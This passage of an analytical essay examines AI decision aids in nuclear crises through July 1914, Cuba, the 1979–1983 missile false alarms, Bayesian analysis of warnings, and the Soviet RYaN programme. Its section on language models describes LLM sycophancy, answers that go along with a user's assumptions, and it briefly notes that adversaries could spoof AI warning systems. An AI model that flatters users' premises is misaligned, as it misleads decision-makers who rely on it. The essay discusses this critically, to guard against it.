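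Governments have a motive to enter this kind of race. Annett, writing for a research institute of the US National Defense University, expects differences in the speed and quality of decisions to be decisive in military competition. Changes in weapons can also leave leaders less time to decide. AI Frontiers reports that hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, can cut that time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Their advantage comes mostly from being detected late, and faster assessment cannot recover the lost time.

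AI decision support can shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide. It is most likely to lengthen it when a physical limit sets the deadline and the leader controls how staff use the time saved. The gain may not last when each side's deadline depends on how fast the other moves. Nobody has measured how often either happens in a real crisis.

### Speed, fear and the "flash war"

Political scientist Michael Horowitz's influential paper *When Speed Kills* (2019) is more about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions, than about AI advisers. Horowitz argued that if such weapons let one side win very quickly, states may fear losing before they can react and so have a reason to strike first.

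In Ellsberg's formula, the fear of a quick defeat raises b, the harm from being struck first, and so lowers the threshold for striking first. The argument is strongest where surprise could settle the outcome, as it might in a short naval clash over the strait. It is weaker between states with nuclear submarines that can survive an attack, because a fast first strike would still bring terrible retaliation, so a, the harm a state suffers even if it strikes first, would stay high. An AI adviser can add to the fear without controlling any weapon if a state believes the adviser will help its rival decide and attack within minutes.

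In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other and the fighting grows before people understand what is happening. He compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when a large automated sell order reached a nervous market in American share futures. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, prices dropped, and other programs stopped trading. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss within the hour.

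A flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash, and its damage would be harder to undo. During the crash, the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two states in a crisis have no authority above them that can stop both sides at once, and they cannot reverse an attack that has sunk a ship.

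In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger. Trading programs chose and made thousands of trades, each within milliseconds. Ships and armies need hours or days to move, and in most states a person still has to order a major attack. AI advisers on both sides could produce new recommendations every second, but nothing would happen until somebody acted on them. The analogy fits best where software on both sides can act by itself, as in cyber operations, air defence or the coastal radars that switched to tracking State B's aircraft. Such automatic reactions could start a crisis at machine speed, but people would still have hours to stop most of what followed.

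### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual example of leaders running out of time. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary waited until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline, and declared war on 28 July.

Russia wanted to support Serbia without provoking Germany. On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, which meant calling up reserves and moving the whole army by rail. That evening he received a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and changed the order to a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the railway schedule for a general one and leave Russia exposed if Germany joined in. The next afternoon the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him to order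 general mobilisation again.

Germany's war plan made Russia's mobilisation order more dangerous. The plan sent most of the army west to defeat France first, because its planners expected Russia to need weeks to get ready. Every day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not made the plan less likely to work. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and on 1 August it declared war.

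That same day, a misleading report from London led Wilhelm to think that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead. Moltke refused, saying that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The year before, the general staff had stopped updating its separate plan for deploying in the east.

Historians disagree about how much any of this caused the war. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the railway schedules pushed governments into it. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990/91) that leaders understood that mobilisation probably meant war, and that Russia mobilised fully because its leaders had come to see war as unavoidable. Fritz Fischer had argued in 1961 that German leaders deliberately risked a European war, and partly wanted one. Hermann von Staabs,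 a general who had run the railway section, later wrote a book disputing Moltke's claim about the trains and arguing that the army could have turned east.

Trachtenberg seems right that the timetables did not cause the decision to fight, but they did remove some alternatives in the last four days. Russia had no workable plan for partial mobilisation, and Wilhelm had no eastern plan to fall back on. The belief that speed would decide the war also did harm. AI Frontiers notes that leaders thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, when they actually favoured the defender. In the formula, a is only what leaders believe they would lose by striking first, and in 1914 their estimate was too low.

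Europe also had more than five weeks between the assassination and Britain's entry into the war on 4 August. Austria-Hungary used much of that time to prepare its ultimatum in secret, and delayed delivering it until the French president had left St Petersburg after meeting the tsar. The other powers had not yet seen the terms, so they could not use those weeks to settle the dispute.

An AI planning aid might have helped Wilhelm by drafting an eastern deployment in hours and showing whether Moltke was right. It might equally have helped Russia mobilise in half the time, which would have frightened Berlin's leaders more and given them even less time to react.

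### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, leaders had days to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they took that time. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on Sunday 14 October. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and President Kennedy heard about them on Tuesday morning. He called together a small group of advisers, later known as the ExComm, and kept the discovery secret.

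On that first day most of the talk was about air strikes, and Kennedy expected to destroy the missiles. Over the following days the advisers found that the Air Force could not promise to hit every missile, and Robert Kennedy and others compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor. A naval blockade would stop further deliveries and leave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to back down, and the president could still order an air strike later. By Saturday 20 October Kennedy and most of the group had settled on the blockade, which he announced on Monday. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles.

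Kennedy said in December 1962 that the group would probably not have chosen so prudently if it had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. He did not know that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, or that they had short-range nuclear weapons. An air strike followed by an invasion could have turned into a nuclear war very quickly. AI Frontiers adds that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous proposals in this crisis came from its frantic early days.

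Kennedy's cautious temperament also mattered. Another president might have spent the same six days planning a better air strike. Waiting was risky too, because Soviet crews were making more missiles ready to fire each day. Deliberation did not bring everyone to agree, and on 27 October, almost two weeks after the missiles were found, the Joint Chiefs of Staff again recommended a large air strike. One case cannot show that more time usually leads to restraint, but the record of these meetings shows that advisers changed their minds for reasons that took days to come out.

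In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had six days to decide because the public and the Soviet government did not know he had found the missiles, so nobody was demanding a response. Image-recognition software might have found them within hours of the U-2 flight, giving him another day or so. But a modern system that sent the same alert to thousands of users would probably make the secret harder to keep. If the news had leaked on Tuesday afternoon, hours after Kennedy was briefed, he would have lost far more time than the software saved.

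## Checking an AI warning of attack

Extra minutes help a leader only if someone uses them to check whether the warning is true. Attacks are so rare that a warning system can detect nearly all of them and still be wrong almost every time it sounds an alarm. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the probability that an alarm is real, based on the system's error rates and the base rate, which here is how likely an attack was before the alarm is taken into account.

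### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose a system checks for missiles at regular intervals. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks made when there is no attack. In calm times, an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 checks. In a crisis, this base rate rises to 1 in 100.

| | Calm | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
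| Checks | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks detected | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1% | about 91% |

Bayes' rule does the same calculation in one line:

P(attack, given an alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, d is the share of attacks the system detects and f is its false-alarm rate. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, which for this system is 990 in both calm and crisis.

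Leaders therefore find the same system more persuasive when they are already afraid. If the base rate of attack really has risen to 1 in 100, they are right to take the alarm more seriously. But if only their fear has risen and the true base rate is still 1 in 100,000, they will treat a 1 per cent chance of attack as a 91 per cent chance. In Ellsberg's model, with a threshold of 60 per cent, that mistake is enough to make striking first look rational. No government can calculate the correct base rate, because there is no record of nuclear attacks to calculate it from.

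The false-alarm rate can also rise in a crisis. Both sides may be moving missiles and jamming radars, and operators may lower the alarm threshold to avoid missing an attack. If false alarms rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent of checks, the chance that an alarm during a crisis is real falls from 91 to 50 per cent. Leaders who know only the peacetime false-alarm rate would trust the alarm too much.

### Counting one sensor twice

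Double counting does far more damage with warnings of attack than with ordinary intelligence reports, because each alarm multiplies the odds by so much.

Suppose State A buys AI warning products from two companies, and both sound an alarm on a calm day. If their errors were independent, the second alarm would multiply the odds of an attack by another factor of 990, raising the chance from about 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. But if both products read the same faulty sensor, the second alarm was bound to follow the first, so it adds no information and the chance is still about 1 per cent. Treating the products as independent would then raise the estimate as much as a real crisis would.

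Many pairs of products will fall in between. Suppose that when one product gives a false alarm, the other also does one time in ten. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 10, which raises the calm-time figure to 9 per cent. The products' separate error rates don't show how often both are wrong at once, so engineers have to record that directly. Two products with different sensors may still fail together if their makers trained them on the same data.

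The best protection against a false warning is to use sensors that respond to different physical effects. In the American system described in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a motor in infrared satellite data, but it will not appear on radar as an object climbing through space.

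### The training data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs missile warning, showed a mass Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo that the display included more than 200 missiles from submarines and that staff could not immediately tell it was false (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

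By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without the president aboard. Six minutes is quick, but it is a large part of the 15 that a missile from a nearby submarine might need to reach its target.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the data came from software that was simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers, and the data somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

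*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a similar Soviet alarm in January 1978. A commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of the simulated Chinese attack, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

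### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. Later the Pentagon's screen also showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

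The cause was a faulty chip in a NORAD communications computer. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s.

The satellites and radars again showed nothing. Different command posts also saw different numbers, and NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, stayed clear. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Even so, it took 32 minutes to end the emergency conference and another minute to stand down the bomber crews, who had started their engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

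For part of that night, screens at both Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed missiles. Both sets of screens relied on the same NORAD computer, so neither could independently confirm the other. Three days later, NORAD recreated the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again during a 17-minute alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and the independent sensors make that plausible. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the alarm had come during serious tension with Moscow or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. In Bayes' rule, tension would have raised the base rate for an attack, and a missile test would have given officials a real launch that they could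 mistake for confirmation of the false one.

### Petrov and the satellites of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Podvig writes that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault.

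Petrov had less independent evidence than the American officers. Operators who looked at the satellite's picture saw no missiles, but the picture came from the same sensors as the alarm. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual, though it could not have detected missiles until some minutes later. Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), but he became certain only when no missiles arrived.

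Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the computer. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him, even in a tense year, and he did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellite system was also new and had given false alarms before. He told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that the alert was suspiciously strong because it had passed "28 or 29 security levels".

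Most of these reasons fit into Bayes' rule. Doubting a surprise attack means assuming a lower base rate, and distrusting a new system means assuming a higher false-alarm rate. The small number of missiles matters because a real attack would rarely begin with so few. If only one attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, while false alarms usually show just a few, the alarm in the earlier example multiplies the odds by about 10 instead of 990. Even at the crisis base rate, the chance of an attack falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent.

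Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds there could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had chosen a view across the edge of the Earth because it normally reduces reflected sunlight, but near the equinox this view could make the reflection much stronger.

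Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and other officers would probably have recognised this one too. At most, they would probably have sent a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. After that, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This argument is convincing for 1983 but less reassuring about the future, because since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that missiles have been launched. Podvig suspects, however, that the actual procedures have changed little.

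### What machine learning changes

Warning systems compared new signals with old ones long before modern AI. In 1980, American satellites matched each heat signal against those of earlier Soviet launches. Machine-learning software learns from examples which features distinguish a missile from a harmless event, and engineers may not know which features it relies on. It can find patterns that people miss, but it depends heavily on its examples, and there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train it on.

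Engineers have to train it on test launches, space launches and simulations instead. A test usually involves a few missiles from a known site, while an attack could involve hundreds, along with jamming and strikes on the sensors themselves. As a rule of thumb, if a system handles n independent cases without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of launches therefore takes about 300 launches without a miss, and showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 quiet checks without an alarm. Engineers can collect that many launches and quiet checks, but they have no real attacks to test on, so n for attacks is zero. The 99 per cent in the example could only come from tests and simulations, with someone assuming that it would hold in an attack.

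Checks that raise no alarm can also mislead if they all come from similar conditions. The 1983 false alarm came at the Soviet satellites' first autumn equinox after the military formally accepted them into service in December 1982. Thousands of checks without an alarm that summer would not have shown that the system could fail at the equinox.

Sensors sometimes cannot distinguish between two objects. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, larger than any launched from that site before. Forden and colleagues show that its speed, its altitude and the parts it dropped closely resembled those of an American Trident missile. A classifier trained on Trident launches and given the same radar data would probably have classified it as a Trident with high confidence.

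Some errors come from clouds or faulty chips, but an adversary can also study a warning system and try to fool it, either to hide an attack or to cause so many false alarms that operators stop reacting. Brown was already worried in June 1980 that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with false data. A 2025 workshop exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, included scenarios in which hastily built AI warning systems are vulnerable to spoofing (fake signals made to look real). These scenarios show what specialists worry about, but they don't measure how often spoofing would work. If an adversary can fool two sensors at once, the sensors' errors are not independent, however different the sensors are.

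Confidence scores can also mislead. A score is well calibrated if, of all the events scored at 90 per cent, about 90 per cent turn out to be real. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, so its scores reflect a base rate of one half. For such a classifier, a score of 99 per cent means that the evidence multiplies the odds of a real event by 99. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that the event is real is only about 0.1 per cent, and at 1 in 100 it is 50 per cent. A screen that shows "99%" in both cases is badly misleading, even if the classifier works as trained. Engineers can correct the scores only if they know the true base rate. They can estimate it for ordinary launches, but would have to guess it for attacks.

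The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that governments may no longer be able to assume they can adequately test and validate the technology in their nuclear systems. That seems too pessimistic about everyday false alarms, which operators can count, but it is hard to dispute for the detection of a real attack.

### Whether more sensors would help

Supporters of AI in early warning reply that it could cut false alarms by combining data from more sensors than human staff can follow. Agahi adds that it could spot unusual readings from broken equipment, which has caused several past nuclear alarms.

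Two past cases give this argument some support. After 1983, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite as a backup, so that it always saw the American missile fields from two very different angles. Forden and colleagues write that at least one of the views would always be free of reflections. Norway had announced its 1995 rocket launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Software that matched radar tracks with launch notices could have identified the rocket at once.

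Some of these improvements don't need AI. After June 1980, NORAD added a program to check that its outgoing warnings matched the incoming data. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, the US Congress's auditor, judged that failures like those of 1979 and 1980 were preventable, but also warned that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

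Adding sensors can even increase false alarms, depending on how the software combines them. If two independent sensors each have the error rates used above, a system that warns only when both detect something gives one false alarm in a million checks and still detects 98 per cent of attacks. But it has to wait for the slower sensor, which leaves the leader less time to decide. A system that warns when either sensor detects something misses almost no attacks, but it gives twice as many false alarms as one sensor alone.

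A fair test would run the AI system beside the existing one for at least a year, on the same live data, with nobody acting on the AI's output. Its developers would have to fix the alarm threshold beforehand. Otherwise they could cut false alarms by making the system less sensitive. The AI would pass this part of the test if it gave fewer false alarms than the existing system and detected at least as many test launches.

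A year should be long enough to show whether an AI system reduces minor alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly 100 a year. At that rate, a drop by half would be noticeable within months. They counted only four alarms serious enough to bring in senior officials in the same period, so showing that AI had halved those could take a decade or more.

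Testers would therefore also need to create rare conditions. They could train the AI without data from around the equinoxes and then test it on equinox sunlight, feed simulated attacks into one part of the system, and have a separate team try to fool the sensors. They should record how often different sensors fail together, and whether the AI becomes less confident when two of its inputs turn out to come from the same source.

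These harder tests matter because operators are more likely to believe a false alarm from a system that rarely gives one. Podvig writes that Soviet operators knew their warning system was unreliable, so they tended to read an ambiguous signal as a malfunction. Cutting the false-alarm rate in the example to 0.01 per cent would raise the chance that a crisis alarm is real from 91 to 99 per cent. Operators would be right to trust the alarm more only if the new rate also held in conditions new to the AI.

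## Checking an AI estimate of an adversary's intentions

A missile alarm usually proves true or false within minutes, as Petrov's did. An estimate of an adversary's intentions builds up over days or months from troop movements, speeches and intercepted calls, and may never be proved right or wrong. If no attack comes, the analysts who predicted one can say that the adversary saw their side was ready and backed down. An AI decision aid that estimates intentions could therefore be wrong for years without anyone finding out, so checking how it reaches its estimates is important.

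### How states misread each other

The American political scientist Robert Jervis described the usual mistakes in judging an adversary's intentions in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People tend to see what they expect, so a leader who already thinks a rival is hostile reads an ambiguous act as hostile and then counts it as fresh evidence. They also overrate how well the other side coordinates. Officials know the muddle in their own government but see a foreign government only from outside, so a blunder by one of its local commanders looks like part of a plan. Finally, they rarely notice how threatening they look, and leaders who have no plan to attack tend to assume that the adversary knows this.

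That last mistake is central to what Jervis called the spiral model. State A disperses its missiles because it is afraid. State B's leaders know they mean no harm, so they see no reason for State A to be afraid and conclude that it is preparing to attack. State B then takes precautions of its own, and State A's leaders draw the same conclusion about State B.

Suppose State A puts the chance that State B is planning an attack at 10 per cent, and then sees State B take five precautions in two weeks. If analysts think each precaution is twice as likely from a state planning an attack as from one that isn't, then by Bayes' rule the odds double five times and the chance rises to 78 per cent. But a state that feared an attack might take the same precautions. If State A's own behaviour has frightened State B so much that it is just as likely to take them without a plan to attack as with one, they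 are no evidence of a plan, and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Collecting more data doesn't correct this error, because each new sighting moves the estimate further in the wrong direction.

The opposite error is to miss a real aggressor. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal that autumn, most analysts accepted that they were there for an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Israel had mobilised that spring for an attack that never came, which made another warning harder to believe.

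Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the adversary is an aggressor and takes restraint for weakness, as Germany did in the 1930s. A frightened adversary needs reassurance and an aggressor needs firmness, and either policy is dangerous if the leader misjudges the adversary. An AI aid therefore has to find evidence that distinguishes a frightened adversary from an aggressive one. Making the aid less alarmist in general would not solve the problem, because it would then miss more real attacks.

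### What the Soviet Union fed into RYaN

The fullest precedent for such an aid is the Soviet programme RYaN (a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack"). *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes its records, which survive mainly in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. In May 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a secret KGB conference that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. KGB officers abroad were to look for signs of a surprise attack.

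A telegram to the KGB's London station in February 1983 listed 20 tasks, including finding out how much blood the blood banks held, where officials might shelter, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. By October, the KGB had filled seven binders with possible indicators. A later catalogue listed 292, some about activity around the White House, including its parking lot.

Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, observes that some of the indicators matched the Soviet side's own preparations for war, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle. He suggests that the KGB was reusing lessons from the German invasion of 1941, when armies needed time to mobilise. But the United States kept a third of its strategic nuclear forces on permanent alert and could have launched them without such preparations.

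The KGB also had a computer model. The main public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. According to the board, the model compared Soviet and American power using 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which about 200 employees kept up to date. The KGB chose factors that it thought had decided the Second World War. On a scale that fixed American power at 100, its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, would have preferred 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45.

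That score measured strength and contained no information about American intentions. KGB analysts treated a score of 45 as a warning only because they assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, and they could not test that assumption with the data they had. A good year for the American economy would have moved the score closer to the danger line even if no American official had considered war.

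The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, is said to have received the model's reports every month. The board suspected that the reports were influential, because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, but it could not tell how far the model influenced them and found no sign of a link to military plans. Fischer found no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi ranked the 292 indicators, weighted them or decided how many would amount to a warning.

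Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, wrote that officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. These reports alarmed headquarters, which demanded more. According to a recollection quoted by the Nuclear Museum, officers had to "peek into windows, count cars and cut facts out of whole cloth".

The records that historians have published show that officers were required to report alarming signs, but they don't show bonuses or promotions for doing so. Officers had little need of such rewards, because leaving out a true sign might have meant missing the start of a nuclear war, while passing on a false one was just following orders. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, instead remembered regular reports that no country meant to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. His account and Gordievsky's may both be right, since Gordievsky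 was describing the early 1980s and the monthly reports that survive date from 1986 to 1989, when relations had improved.

### The Able Archer exercise of November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board in September, and the United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Nuclear Museum notes that Soviet officials believed these missiles could fly 2,500 kilometres and hit Moscow with almost no warning. Their actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow.

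The exercise was almost certain to produce the kind of signs RYaN was designed to detect. Jones, a historian at the National Security Archive, points out that US aircraft had flown thousands of troops to Europe under radio silence, that staff put on chemical protection suits, and that NATO tested a new format for nuclear orders. A version of the KGB's catalogue dated a year later has entries that match all of these.

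That autumn, other signs had explanations unrelated to NATO's plans for the Soviet Union. In late October, Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between London and Washington. The United States had tightened security because of the bombing of US Marines in Beirut, and the messages were about the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony. According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters told its stations on 8 or 9 November that American bases had gone on alert, which was false, and suggested that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun.

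Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The Advisory Board reported that Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". In 2021 the US government released documents indicating that the commander of a Soviet air army had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The journalist Fred Kaplan used these documents in *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) to argue that the two sides had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worry about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn.

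The historian Simon Miles thinks the near miss is a myth. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used archives from across the former Soviet bloc and found that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. Miles argues that most of the story comes from Gordievsky's recollections. None of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out connects RYaN with the exercise. Soviet leaders who wrote otherwise candid memoirs do not mention it. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

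Fischer concluded in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a 1997 study for the CIA, that the Soviet fear was more genuine than staged. After the Stasi files appeared, he wrote that Gordievsky's cables had mesmerised most commentators, himself more than anyone. He now thought the Soviets were nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

Those who believe war was close reply that many Soviet records are still closed, and that Andropov was in hospital, where important conversations may have gone unrecorded. That is possible, but Miles has the better evidence about what Soviet leaders believed. The evidence of danger is stronger at lower levels of command, where some Soviet commanders raised their forces' alert. If NATO had done the same, two air forces on alert would have faced each other across Germany, with many chances for an accident. The American officers in charge saw the unusual Soviet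 activity and did nothing. The board called this the right decision, but said they had made it on instinct, without guidance. RYaN is therefore a good example of a badly designed warning programme, but weak evidence that such a programme nearly caused a war.

### Acting on an unlikely explanation

The board criticized American intelligence most harshly, because it had told the president in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board wanted analysts to set out every major explanation and weigh each by its probability and by the risk of wrongly rejecting it. The calculation for 1984 might look like this, with invented numbers.

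| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Harm if the US wrongly rejects it | Probability × harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda to stop new American missiles | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| A power struggle in Moscow | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Real fear of an American attack | 20% | 100 | 20 |

Real fear is the least likely explanation here, but ignoring it has by far the largest expected harm. An AI aid that reported only the most probable explanation would omit the possibility of real fear.

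But the KGB could have used the same arithmetic to justify RYaN. An officer who put the chance of an American surprise attack at 1 per cent, and the harm of missing it at 10,000, would have concluded that Moscow should behave as though one were coming. The method works only if it also includes the harm each response would do if the explanation behind it were wrong. NATO would lose a little training if it toned down an exercise and the Soviet fear turned out to be fake, whereas Moscow would start a nuclear war if it struck first and no American attack was coming.

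### Questions to ask about a modern aid

Analysts should first find out who chose the indicators. The KGB based its indicators on its own side's habits. Developers can unintentionally build the same bias into an AI system by training it mostly on their own country's exercises, and they have little other data to use. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Specialists on the adversary should review the list and record how often each indicator appears in an ordinary month. If each of 292 indicators appeared by chance in 5 per cent of weeks, an ordinary week would produce about 15 apparent signs of war.

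The aid should also count the warning signs that are missing. Suppose there are ten independent signs, each of which appears in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks and 50 per cent of weeks before an attack, and only one appears this week. That sign alone multiplies the odds of an attack by five, but each of the nine missing signs multiplies them by about 0.56, so all ten together cut the odds to about a fortieth of what they were. If a station reported only the signs that appeared, headquarters would raise its estimate of the odds when it should lower it.

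The aid's output can also mislead commanders by changing what people collect next. Suppose a satellite passes over a missile base twice a day and photographs launchers moving on one pass. The aid raises its threat score, so commanders order eight passes a day, and four of them now show movement. Sightings have quadrupled, although the launchers are moving as often as before. An aid that counts sightings will raise its score again, and commanders may order still more passes, much as Moscow kept demanding more reports. Engineers can prevent this by basing the score on the share of passes that show movement. They should also keep some collection on a schedule that does not depend on the score.

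Finally, the system needs to store its inputs, settings and software version so that an analyst can reconstruct the score, then remove one report and run it again. If State A's estimate falls from 70 to 30 per cent when one intercepted call is removed, the president should hear about that call before hearing the percentage. An LLM's written explanation is a poor substitute for this test, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the number.

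### What large language models add

RYaN's officers sent in fragments of information. An LLM can turn thousands of fragments into a page of clear prose, but that page can hide a disagreement. Suppose three analysts put the chance of attack at 10 per cent and a fourth, who has a source inside the adversary's defence ministry, puts it at 90. The average is 30 per cent, and a summary might describe the risk as "moderate", which none of the four believes. The president needs to know that one analyst disagrees and why. Human writers also hide disagreement. The board complained that the 1984 estimates defended one strong interpretation by explaining away the facts that didn't fit, and an LLM could do the same in every briefing, within seconds.

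LLMs also tend to go along with the assumptions of the person asking, which AI researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training on human ratings, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. An official who asks "What does this dispersal tell us about State B's attack plan?" has already assumed that a plan exists, and the answer will probably describe one. In Jervis's terms, the official sees what he or she expects, and the LLM's answer then looks like a second opinion. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) argues that AI could reinforce leaders' existing inclinations in this way and make them overconfident, for example about how easily a first strike would destroy an enemy's forces. A simple precaution is to ask the question twice, once assuming that State B plans to attack and once assuming that it is acting out of fear, and to distrust any conclusion that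 changes with the assumption.

The inputs may be false as well. Anyone can now produce a convincing recording of a general or a satellite image of a burning airfield, and a decision aid that reads social media will ingest them. If forty accounts repeat the recording, the software may treat it as forty separate reports. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that during the May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander announcing a nuclear alert spread online, along with fabricated images of destroyed airfields. They give no source for this and do not show that either government believed the fakes, so their account illustrates the danger but is weak evidence of it.

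Fakes can also make leaders doubt true reports. If State B's president appears on video promising not to attack, State A's analysts may dismiss a real attempt at reassurance as synthetic. A decision aid should therefore show its estimate with and without unverified material, and governments need a way to confirm messages directly with each other.

### Slovic and Lin's argument, and a reply

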